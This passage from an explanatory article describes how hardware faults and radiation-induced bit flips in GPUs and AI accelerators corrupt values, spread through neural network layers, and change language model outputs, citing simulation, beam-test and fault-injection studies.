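Nobody can watch an error spread from gate to gate inside a working GPU, so Tung and colleagues simulated it, using the gate-level model and stuck-at faults described earlier. The 63 test programs included matrix multiplications, and the whole campaign took over three million simulator hours, or about 340 years on a single simulator.

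The roughly 25,000 silent corruptions contained about 600 million wrong values, or 24,000 per case on average.

| What the wrong value was | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| A valid number, but not the right one | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Most of the zeros came from faults in control logic, which can stop a calculation from running or send its result to the wrong place. The output memory started out filled with zeros, so any location that never received its result still held zero at the end. Real programs often reuse memory, in which case a skipped calculation would leave an old number behind. The large share of zeros may therefore be partly due to how the experiment prepared its memory.

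Many training programs check for NaN and infinity as signs of trouble. In this simulation, such a check would have caught only about one wrong value in 100. Tung and colleagues explain that setting every exponent bit to 1 usually requires several flips. However, any FP32 number from 1 up to 2 has the exponent field 01111111, so a single flip of the top bit turns it into infinity or NaN.

How much output a fault corrupted depended heavily on its location. A GPU consists of many nearly identical processor blocks, each with its own arithmetic units, control logic and small cache. Faults in control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of a block's output, because one scheduling circuit serves many calculations. Faults in the cache and data buffers also spread widely. A fault in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted fewer values, but most faults occur in these units because they take up most of the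 chip's area.

The table counts wrong values, not faults, so one control fault that wipes out half of a large output weighs more than thousands of arithmetic faults that each spoil a few numbers. So the table isn't evidence that half of all faults produce zeros.

Fewer than 40% of the valid but wrong numbers had just one flipped bit. In earlier data from Alibaba on CPUs, the share was 72 to 98%. The flips in the GPU were most common in the lowest bits and became rarer towards the highest, so the exponent was affected least. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the exponent's simpler circuits.

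The wrong values also formed regular patterns. The GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together, and several threads may share one damaged circuit. Depending on the fault, the errors repeated at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position. In simulations of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, Tyagi and colleagues found that one fault in a matrix-multiplication unit corrupted 3 × 3 patches of the output, with the same bit flipped in every wrong number. A fault in a cache line corrupted an entire row.

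These percentages and the number of cases come from injected, pre-screened faults, so they don't measure failure rates in service. Tung and colleagues also used only stuck-at faults, and their model had two processor blocks, while a real data-centre GPU can have more than 100. They argue that other local defects would send errors along the same paths through the circuit and so produce similar patterns. That seems plausible for which bits go wrong, but we can infer little from it about how often they do, because a slow path causes errors only when a signal arrives late.

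### What defective GPUs do in practice

Real defective GPUs show some of the same patterns. Lei and colleagues examined one whose matrix multiplications produced errors in groups of four neighbouring values, repeated at regular intervals across the output. They traced the errors to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, whose ordinary vector circuits computed the same inputs correctly.

On another GPU, they repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times. A value that should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰ occasionally came out as a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. One defect can therefore produce several kinds of wrong value from identical inputs, whereas a simple stuck wire would produce the same wrong value each time.

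Zheng and colleagues compared matrix multiplications in different number formats on four defective GPUs. All four computed correctly in BF16 and FP16, the short formats common in training, but each failed in FP32, FP64 or both. They suggest that circuits for longer formats are larger and so have more places for a defect. Four GPUs are too few to show that short formats are safe, and the faulty matrix unit that Lei and colleagues found was multiplying BF16 numbers.

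The size of the errors varied just as much. In FP32, one GPU's results were off by less than 0.001, while another's were off by as much as about 20,000. One GPU got every FP64 multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, yet standard hardware monitoring did not detect the fault. Zheng and colleagues compared error reports, status registers, performance counters, clock speeds and temperatures on healthy and defective GPUs, and found nothing that distinguished them. Memory error counts did not help either, so the defect was detectable only from the results of the calculations.

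### Accelerators in a particle beam

Researchers can study particle strikes directly by placing a running chip in front of a particle accelerator. In October 2016, NASA tested a small NVIDIA processor, the Jetson TX1, with 200 MeV protons (Wyrwas, 2017, *Proton Testing of nVidia Jetson TX1*). Casey (2022) presented NASA tests of small AI accelerators from Intel and Google using gamma rays, heavy ions and protons.

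Interest in radiation faults has grown because several companies want to put AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant but the atmosphere no longer shields the chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-hardened chips for these data centres because they cost more, run more slowly and are several manufacturing generations behind. Companies are therefore trying ordinary data-centre chips. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100 has already trained a small language model in space.

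*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for space-based AI infrastructure, and reports the first radiation tests of a high-performance machine-learning accelerator, Google's Trillium TPU. The researchers aimed a 67 MeV proton beam at the chip while it ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

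They measured exposure in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. They expect a chip in the planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, to absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's main memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tested, and they found no permanent failure from accumulated radiation.

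Individual strikes were a bigger problem. Silent corruption occurred about once every 14 to 20 rad, depending on the program, and came from the logic and small memories on the processor chip. About once every 44 rad, the main memory produced an error that its error-correcting code could detect but not repair. Silent corruption was therefore more than twice as frequent as these detected memory errors.

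At one silent corruption per 17 rad, a chip in orbit would have about nine a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that this is roughly one in 3 million inferences (single uses of the trained network) if each takes a second. They consider this rate probably acceptable for inference but say the effect on training needs more study. If 10,000 such chips trained one network together, a silent corruption would occur somewhere in the cluster about every six minutes.

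The estimate leaves out any flips that the program masked, because the test programs stopped at the first significant error. It also leaves out the effects of the heavier nuclei found in cosmic rays in orbit, which deposit more charge per strike than the protons in the test beam.

Measurements from orbit could help settle this. Google launched a fridge-sized prototype satellite on 1 October 2026 (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). It carries four TPUs, and Google will use it to study how radiation and extreme temperatures affect them (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

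### Realistic corruption and a random bit flip

Many experiments on neural networks imitate a hardware fault by flipping one randomly chosen bit. This is a reasonable model of a particle strike on a memory cell, but a single flipped bit in stored data is also the error that error-correcting codes repair best. One random flip is a poor model of a damaged circuit.

| | One random bit flip | Damaged GPU in the simulation by Tung and colleagues |
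|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | One | About 24,000 per silent corruption, on average |
| Flipped bits in each wrong but valid number | One | More than one in over 60% of cases |
| Most affected bits | All equally likely | Low mantissa bits |
| Zeros | Very rare | About half of the wrong values |
| Position | Anywhere | Often at regular intervals |

Experiments with random bit flips may exaggerate how extreme the wrong numbers are while greatly understating how many there are. A random flip in an FP32 number has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, the one whose flip turned 0.375 into a 39-digit number. In the simulated GPU, however, the exponent was the part least likely to change. Random-flip experiments also usually corrupt a calculation only once, whereas a damaged circuit can cause an error every time the program uses that circuit.

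Tung and colleagues propose a more realistic method that still runs in ordinary software. The experimenter picks the damaged hardware unit, then draws the positions, the types of wrong value and the flipped bits from the distributions measured in the simulation. Tyagi and colleagues took a similar approach in their training experiments, using more than 6,000 error patterns from simulated H100 circuits. Both groups included NVIDIA engineers with access to the company's chip designs. Researchers without such access have mostly had to rely on random bit flips, so much of the evidence on how networks respond to hardware faults still comes from them.

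## Why do most wrong numbers leave a network's output unchanged while a few ruin it?

The harm a wrong number does depends mostly on how far it is from the correct one. A single bit flip can change a number by less than 1% or multiply it by more than 10³⁸. A network's operations often absorb small deviations, but several pass huge numbers on or spread them further.

### What one flip does to 0.01

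Exponent bit j, counting up from 0, contributes 2^j to a floating-point number's exponent. Flipping it therefore changes the number by a factor of

2^(2^j)

Flipping exponent bit j of a BF16 number multiplies its magnitude by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for values that are finite before and after the flip. The factor is only 2 for the lowest exponent bit (j = 0), but about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the highest (j = 7).

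BF16 can't represent 0.01 exactly. The nearest number is 1.28125 × 2⁻⁷, or about 0.01001, which has the exponent field 01111000.

| Bit that flips | Before the flip | Value after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | −0.01 |
| Exponent bit 7 (top) | 0 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent bit 6 | 1 | 5.4 × 10⁻²² |
| Exponent bit 5 | 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Exponent bit 4 | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Exponent bit 3 | 1 | 0.000039 |
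| Exponent bit 2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Exponent bit 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0 | 0.0139 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 | 0.01007 |

Only one of the 16 possible bit flips produces a huge number. Flipping the top mantissa bit changes the value by about 40%, and no mantissa flip can change an ordinary number by more than 50%. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) proves more generally that mantissa flips in a network's weights cause a bounded error, while the worst-case error from exponent flips grows doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits.

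The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number's original value. In BF16 and FP32, the top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude and 1 for the rest. Flipping it turns 0.01 into a huge number but turns 5 into about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸, which is practically zero. The flip turns 1.0, whose mantissa is zero, into infinity, and turns every other number between 1 and 2, such as 1.5, into NaN. *TreeFI* (2026) describes an experiment on one layer of ResNet8, a small image network, with 65,536 flips at each of two bit positions. Even at the same position, the effect on the network's accuracy depended strongly on the original value.

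The damage also depends on the number format. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.01 into about 655, whereas the same flip in BF16 gives about 3.4 × 10³⁶. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of language model inference, found BF16 more vulnerable than FP16 for this reason. Flipping FP16's top exponent bit still does a lot of damage. In the same study, the language model Phi scored 62.79% on a set of yes/no questions when that bit flipped, compared with 80.46% to 92.89% for flips in other positions.

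### Through the layers

Suppose an activation should be 0.01. A bit flip in the mantissa could change it to 0.0139, while one in the exponent could change it to 3.4 × 10³⁶.

The value next enters a dot product, the weighted sum that each neuron computes. If its weight is 0.1, the mantissa flip adds 0.00039 to the sum, which hardly matters if the sum is around 1. The exponent flip adds 3.4 × 10³⁵, so the other inputs no longer affect the result. In a fully connected layer, every neuron uses every activation from the layer before, so either flip makes thousands of sums wrong. A wrong weight affects only one neuron's sum at first, but does so for every input the network processes.

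ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero, removes an error if the correct and wrong sums are both negative. It also limits some huge errors. If the weight were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the sum would be about −3.4 × 10³⁵, and ReLU would turn it into zero. The neuron's output would then be off only by its correct value. But a huge positive sum passes through ReLU unchanged.

Many image networks then use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small group of neighbours and discards the others. In a group of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.01, changing 0.01 to 0.0139 has no effect, but changing it to 3.4 × 10³⁶ makes it the largest value, so max pooling keeps it.

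Normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard size, which shrinks a huge wrong value but can also shrink or erase the correct ones. A common method divides each value by the layer's root mean square, a kind of average size. If a bit flip turns one value into 655 in a layer of 4,096 values that are otherwise about 1 in size, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 10. Dividing by it reduces the wrong value to about 64 and the 4,095 correct values to about a tenth of what they should be. If the wrong value is 3.4 × 10³⁶, its square is too large for FP32 and becomes infinity, and dividing by infinity turns all 4,096 values into zero.

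Softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The road-sign network's scores of 2.5 and 1.875 become 65% and 35%. Adding 0.004 to the lower score moves the shares by about a tenth of a percentage point, while a huge score gets a share of 100%. Language models also use softmax in attention, the step that sets how much each earlier word contributes to the current one. If one attention score is huge, only that word contributes, and the result has a normal size but the wrong content.

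A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. This dilutes a small error from the block, because the correct input is still part of the sum. But the sum also carries errors forward to every later block. In many language models, each block normalises only its own copy of the running sum, so a huge number in the sum itself can persist almost to the end of the network.

Xia and colleagues measured some of these effects in two small language models. They flipped four random bits in each of many outputs of one component, then compared the later layers with those of a fault-free run. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers from which attention computes its scores, shrank greatly at the softmax and at the residual addition after it. Errors in most other components reached the residual sum at full size.

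NaN spreads more easily than any other wrong value, because any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. One NaN among the inputs to a fully connected layer makes every sum in that layer NaN.

### How often a flip changed the label in early image networks

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, measured how often a flipped bit gets through all these steps. They tested four image classifiers that are now mostly of historical interest: ConvNet, which chooses between 10 labels, and AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, which choose between 1,000. They ran the networks in a simulator that imitated a specialised chip. In each run, they flipped one bit in the small storage cells of the arithmetic units and counted the result as wrong if the top label differed from that of a fault-free run. They made 3,000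 random flips per storage cell.

The tests covered three floating-point formats and three fixed-point ones, which use a set number of bits for the whole-number part and the rest for the fraction. In AlexNet, a bit flip changed the top label in 0.38% of runs with FP32. The rate was 7.19% with a 32-bit fixed-point format that had 21 whole-number bits, 240 times the rate with a 32-bit format that had only five, because the shorter whole-number part can't hold such large wrong values. NiN's rate fell from 1.62% in FP32 to 0.28% in FP16.

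In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the label. Flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, which fits the arithmetic above, because most of the correct values were close to zero. Li and colleagues found that in AlexNet, 80% of the wrong activation values that changed the label lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of those that left the label unchanged.

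The position of the layer also mattered. AlexNet and CaffeNet normalise values after each of their first two layers, and errors in those layers rarely changed the label. Errors in the fully connected layers at the end changed it more often, because those layers spread an error to all their outputs at once and directly affect the ranking of labels. NiN has neither normalisation nor fully connected layers, and the rate of label changes was roughly the same in all its layers. ConvNet had the highest rates of the four networks. It has few layers, no normalisation and only 10 labels, so even a small change could alter the ranking.

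In AlexNet, max pooling and ReLU masked an average of 84.36% of errors before the last layer. Only about 5.5% of the errors that reached that layer changed the ranking. An error could therefore alter many activation values without changing the label, as long as the deviations were small.

Li, Hari and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, which collected estimates from later studies of image and driving networks. Where those studies gave a figure, the chance that one transient error would change the output ranged from about 0.09% to 1%. The studies used different fault models and number formats, so the range is little help in judging which network is safest. The 2025 article also gives the ratio between the two 32-bit formats as 260 and calls them floating-point, but the original paper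 clearly describes them as fixed-point.

### The same pattern in language models

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the inputs of GPU instructions while six small language models ran. They counted any change in the generated text as silent corruption, a stricter test than checking whether the top label changed.

In a 32-bit number, bits 0 to 22 are the mantissa, bits 23 to 30 the exponent, and bit 31 the sign. Flips in bits 0 to 12 silently changed the text in less than 1% of runs. For bits 16 to 28 the rate never exceeded 1.15%, even though that range includes several exponent bits. The table for 0.01 suggests that this is because flipping a middle exponent bit usually makes a small number even smaller, while flipping one of the lowest exponent bits changes it by a modest factor. For bit 30, the top exponent bit, the rate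 reached 23.4% in GPT-2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2. In one traced case, a flip turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips of the sign bit did far less harm than flips of bit 30. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* likewise found that only exponent flips had a measurable effect on training.

Chai and colleagues also measured how often a wrong output from each component changed the text. In language models too, the last layer was the most vulnerable and normalisation the least. Errors from the last layer, which scores every possible next word, changed the text in up to about 18% of cases. The figure was roughly 3 to 6% for attention and the other main layers, and generally below 2% for normalisation layers.

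### What theory can guarantee

Experiments can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and faults. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved limits that hold for every input and every choice of faulty neurons. They treat a network as an approximation of some correct function. Suppose that its output is always within ε′ of the correct value, and that its users can accept a deviation of up to ε. For a network with one layer of neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1, they proved that N neurons can crash and output zero without breaking the limit if

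N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

where w is the largest weight between the neurons and the output. If ε is 0.1, ε′ is 0.04 and w is 0.01, the network can lose any six neurons. The bound is tight, meaning that in the worst case a seventh crash breaks the limit. For this to happen, the crashes must hit neurons with the largest weights, on an input for which those neurons all output nearly 1 and the network is already off by ε′ in the same direction.

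A faulty neuron may also send an arbitrary value instead of zero. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume that this value can't exceed some limit C. For one faulty neuron followed by d further layers of N neurons each, their bound on the change in the output becomes

C × w_out × (K × N × w)^d

Here K is the steepest slope of the neurons' activation function, w is the largest weight in the layers, and w_out is the largest weight leading to the output. With K = 1, N = 1,000 and w = 0.1, each layer multiplies the possible deviation by 100, so three layers multiply it by a million. A network reaches this bound only if every weight is as large as possible and all the deviations push in the same direction, so the bound is far too high for most networks.

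If there is no limit C on the values neurons can send, no network can tolerate even one neuron that sends arbitrary values, because a faulty neuron in the last layer can always send a value large enough to outweigh all the others. BF16 limits values to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too high to help. This agrees with the experiments, in which formats with a smaller range let fewer errors through. Software can also impose a lower limit by clipping values to a range.

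In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) studied random neuron crashes instead of the worst case. They proved that computing the effect exactly, or even to within a constant margin, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Checking every combination of crashed neurons would take 2ⁿ runs for n neurons. They therefore derived an approximation that takes about as long to compute as one run of the network.

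In a simple example from their paper, a network outputs the average of n neurons, each of which should output 1 but crashes with probability p. The crashes lower the output by p on average, however many neurons there are. But the variance, which measures how much the result differs from one set of crashes to another, is about p/n. For p = 0.001, the standard deviation is about 0.003 with 100 neurons and 0.0003 with 10,000. If the output depends on only one of the neurons, the variance stays at about p however large n is.

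El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that deep networks can also have a variance that falls as 1/n, under four main conditions:

- Crashes are independent and rare, with p no higher than about one in 1,000.
- Each layer has at least about 100 neurons.
- The neurons' function is smooth.
- Neighbouring neurons compute similar things, so that a wider layer is a finer-grained version of a narrower one.

In their tests on networks that recognise handwritten digits, the variance did fall as 1/n. They also trained small networks with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and makes networks more robust. When they used their estimate to rank the networks by amount of dropout, 3.6% of pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 31.7% for a worst-case bound.

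Neither theory describes a modern network on a GPU very well. The 2017 proof requires an activation function that levels off, but ReLU has no upper limit. The 2019 paper notes that its approximation can fail for ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. It also targets neuromorphic hardware, where each neuron is a separate physical part. On a GPU, one circuit performs calculations for many neurons, so a fault can corrupt many activation values together, often setting them to something other than zero.

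### Distributed knowledge and indispensable weights

In Piuri's simulations of small neural networks, reported in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (2001), even single errors had a significant effect, and retraining the damaged network didn't remove it completely. Piuri argued that an error can't be confined to one part of a network because the computation is spread over the whole of it. He therefore disagreed with the common argument that networks are naturally robust because their knowledge is spread over many weights, so no single weight should matter much.

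Large language models provide a more extreme counterexample. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that setting a single "super weight" to zero could destroy a model's ability to generate text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing.

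Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models. Performance collapsed in all five. In OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, because picking the most likely of four answers is easier than writing text.

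In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights instead and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that not every language model collapses in this way. But those five models may have super weights that are not among their largest weights. A super weight is identified by the extremely large activation value it causes, which the model then depends on. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights caused the largest of these activations in all 1,000 texts tested.

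Other researchers have found small groups of indispensable neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 language models and reports that switching off as few as three neurons can cause a sudden collapse. The number varies widely between models. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), switching off five neurons was enough to collapse one model that handles images and text, but it took at least 1,200 to collapse another.

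The robustness argument therefore roughly holds for a randomly chosen weight, but it doesn't guarantee that every weight is safe to change. Researchers found these critical weights and neurons by searching for them. A random fault in one of OLMo-7B's weights has only about a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting any particular weight. By contrast, 1 in 16 random bit flips in a BF16 weight hits the top exponent bit, which makes any weight with a magnitude below 2 enormous, infinite or NaN. Random flips are much more likely to do harm by making an ordinary weight huge than by erasing an indispensable one.

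Super weights reverse the usual pattern, in which shrinking a number to almost zero is fairly harmless. They also break the 2019 theory's condition that many neurons share the work. But their function doesn't have to depend on one weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting OLMo-1B's super weight and then training a small patch to one row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance by spreading the work over many weights instead of restoring the original one.

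### Why the most harmful flips can also be the rarest

Flips of the top exponent bit do the most harm, but exponent bits flipped least often in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues. The total harm depends on both how often each bit flips and what each flip does.

Suppose flipping the top exponent bit changes a model's output 24% of the time and flipping any other bit changes it 0.5% of the time, roughly as Chai and colleagues found for Llama 3.2. If all 32 bits are equally likely to flip, the top exponent bit causes about 61% of the changed outputs. If it flips only a tenth as often as each of the others, its share falls to about 13%, and the average chance that a flip changes the output falls by roughly half. A particle strike in a memory cell is closer to the first case, and a damaged arithmetic circuit is closer to the second.

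The simulation's bit statistics also leave out wrong values that were zero, infinity or NaN. About half of all the wrong values were zeros, and in each of those, every exponent bit that should have been 1 was 0. The statistics therefore undercount exponent changes, but most of these changes made the number smaller. One zero is usually harmless, but a fault that zeroes thousands of values can erase much of a layer's output.

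Even rare exponent flips may matter when a fault corrupts many numbers. The average silent corruption in the simulation contained nearly 12,000 numbers that were wrong but valid. If the top exponent bit had flipped from 0 to 1 in just one in 10,000 of them, the average corruption would still have contained about one huge number.

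## What do users see when a running model is hit by a hardware fault?

A wrong number in a running model can spoil one answer or thousands, depending on where it occurs. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a request arrives, the server runs the whole prompt through the network and stores some of the results, called keys and values, in the key-value cache (KV cache) as a record of the conversation so far. It then runs the network once for each new token, using the same weights every time and reading the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

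| Where the problem is | Requests affected | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| An activation value | Usually one | The request finishes |
| The KV cache of one conversation | The rest of that conversation | The server deletes the cache |
| The KV cache of a shared prompt | Every request that begins with that prompt | The server evicts the damaged block |
| A weight in memory | Every request to that copy of the model | The server reloads the weights |
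| A defective chip | Every request that reaches the chip while the fault is active | Someone removes the chip |

Reloading the weights doesn't stop errors from a defective chip, because the damaged circuit keeps producing new ones. An activation error that occurs while the server is processing the prompt can also affect later steps, because it can corrupt keys and values that stay in the cache.

Many applications put the same instructions before every user's message. vLLM, a widely used serving program, computes the keys and values for these instructions once and stores them in blocks of memory that all requests share. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped bits in these blocks and compared the answers before and after. Only answers to requests that used the damaged block changed. The damage did not fade over 100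 successive requests, and a popular prompt can stay in the cache indefinitely.

### How one wrong token changes the rest of an answer

At each step, the network scores every possible next token. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to choose one, picks the highest-scoring token, so a small error changes the text only where the top two scores are nearly tied. But each chosen token is part of the input for all later steps, so one different choice can change all the text after it.

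Suppose a model is calculating how many apples a shop has left if it starts with 12, receives 5 and sells 3. It should write 12 + 5 = 17 and then 17 − 3 = 14. If an error turns the plus into a minus, the model may write 12 − 5 = 7 and then 7 − 3 = 4. The arithmetic after the error is correct, and the chip may be working perfectly by then. In dependability terms, the wrong token is a failure of one step and a fault for the next. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) shows a real case in which a plus became a minus in the second step of a solution and made the final answer wrong.

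A classifier has no such loop, so a transient error while the road-sign network labels one photograph can't affect the next. Such an error rarely changes even that one label, according to the studies of image and driving networks collected by Li and colleagues, but when it does, the car may act on the wrong label.

The effect of an error on generated text depends on when it occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports tests of three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 tasks, with one flipped bit per run. On yes/no questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 83.71% to 79.47% when the flip hit an activation value while the model was computing the first token. Flips at later steps made no difference, because the first token was already the answer. For one maths problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At most of these steps, the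 model still solved the problem almost every time, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suggest that these two steps produce tokens on which the reasoning depends, such as the numbers in a calculation.

A damaged weight can change the text at any token. If each token has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being changed, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

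Models sometimes recover from a wrong token. Sun and colleagues compared maths answers with and without written reasoning (chain-of-thought). When activation values were wrong only during the reasoning, the final answers were about as accurate as in fault-free runs. Damaged weights lowered accuracy by roughly 10% with reasoning and by more without it. If the wrong token is in the final answer, the model has no later step in which to correct it.

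### Thirteen million injected faults

Earlier research had concluded that much smaller language models were quite resilient to transient faults. Sun and colleagues tested this claim with more than 13 million runs, mainly on versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 with 7 or 8 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, maths, translation, summarising and answering questions about a text. In each run, the researchers flipped one or two bits in an activation value, or two bits in a stored weight. They left out single-bit flips in weights because they assumed an error-correcting code would repair them.

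On average, scores fell by 2.28% relative to fault-free runs. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5 doing maths with a damaged weight. Multiple-choice scores fell by an average of 1.65%, and scores on tasks that require generated text fell by 3.2%. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rate the right option above the others, so small errors often don't change its answer. These figures are drops per injected fault and don't measure how often a real service would lose accuracy, because nearly all real requests run without a fault.

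Damaged weights did more harm than wrong activation values, which Sun and colleagues traced to how the errors spread. A wrong weight affects every token in the text, whereas a wrong activation value initially affects only the numbers for one token. Normalisation often shrinks the wrong value before attention can pass it to other tokens.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* reports a similar difference for code. On one programming test, average accuracy fell from 42.43% to 40.18% when a bit flipped in an activation during prompt processing, and to 38.23% when a bit flipped in a weight. Flips in the KV cache did less damage than flips in weights, lowering accuracy on a set of science questions by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points. However, some layers were much more sensitive than others. In one model, accuracy was 82.50% with flips in layer 8 of the cache and 73.33% with flips in layer 9.

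### Model size, experts and short number formats

Sun and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and found no clear relationship between size and the loss of accuracy per fault. If every stored bit is equally likely to flip, the largest model will also have about 21 times as many flips as the smallest.

Chai and colleagues found that the larger of two models in the same family was less likely to crash or change its text. The two findings may both be right, because Chai and colleagues counted every crash and every changed token, whereas Sun and colleagues measured test scores. Chai and colleagues also used small models, with at most 3.2 billion weights. These experiments didn't test how size affects today's largest commercial models.

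A mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. A damaged expert does nothing when the router doesn't pick it, which could make these models less sensitive to faults, but two studies disagree about whether it does on multiple-choice questions. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a damaged weight reduced accuracy on these questions less in a mixture-of-experts model than in a similar ordinary model. Sun and colleagues found the opposite, though their mixture-of-experts model did better than the ordinary one when generating text. They explain that multiple-choice questions need only one pass through the network, in which about a quarter of the tokens may use a given expert, and later layers then spread the error to all the other tokens. Each study compared just one pair of models, so differences between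 the models could explain the disagreement.

The router is a weak point. When Sun and colleagues flipped bits only in router weights during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs. In 47.4% of those runs, the translation changed by at least one token. But routers are tiny (less than 0.1% of the weights in the model that *Not All Errors Are Equal* covers), so a random fault will rarely hit one.

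Quantisation, which stores weights as short whole numbers to save memory, made a much clearer difference. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy after two bit flips in a weight. A flip can make a BF16 weight enormous, but a 4-bit whole number has only 16 possible values, so a flip can change it only by a limited amount.

### Crashes, rewordings and garbled text

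Most single faults change nothing a user can see. In experiments by Chai and colleagues, an average of 21.7% of runs with one flipped bit ended abnormally, so about 78% produced the same text as without the flip. With eight flips per run, the average that ended abnormally rose to 85.6%.

Most of the abnormal runs were crashes or errors that the system reported. Even flips in the low bits of a number, which hardly ever changed the text silently, caused crashes or reported errors in about 17% of runs on average. The GPU instructions that Chai and colleagues corrupted calculate memory addresses as well as activation values, and an invalid address usually stops the program. The user then sees an error message, or a delay while the server tries again. Experiments that change only weights and activation values miss most of these crashes.

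Changed text is often still acceptable. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often a changed answer is actually wrong. They flipped either the sign bit or the top mantissa bit of a number in a shared KV-cache block while Qwen3-8B answered questions that it normally got right. The results for the mantissa bit were:

| Task | Answers that changed | Share of changed answers that were wrong |
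|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 13% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 59% |

There are many ways to write a correct program, so a different one may work just as well. A trivia answer is only a few words long, and changing the words usually changes the answer.

Healthy servers also produce different wordings. They process requests in batches, and a change in the batch can alter rounding enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. This alone changed 11% of the programming answers, though it made none wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, it made 1.5% of answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a bit flip. So a changed answer gives a user little reason to suspect the hardware.

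Garbled text is easier to notice. In Sun and colleagues' maths test, 13.28% of Qwen2.5's outputs with a damaged weight were distorted, for example by repeated or meaningless tokens. With wrong activation values, about 1% of outputs were distorted. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight have a 12.5% chance of including the top exponent bit, so most of the distorted outputs in the weight test probably came from weights that became enormous. But Falcon3 produced fewer distorted outputs, so the damage also depends on the model.

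Some outputs are readable but obviously strange. *Not All Errors Are Equal* describes a DeepSeek model that switched from English to Chinese after a fault. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the weights of reasoning and coding models. They found the same mixing of languages, as well as answers that stopped before the reasoning was complete.

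### Fluent but wrong answers

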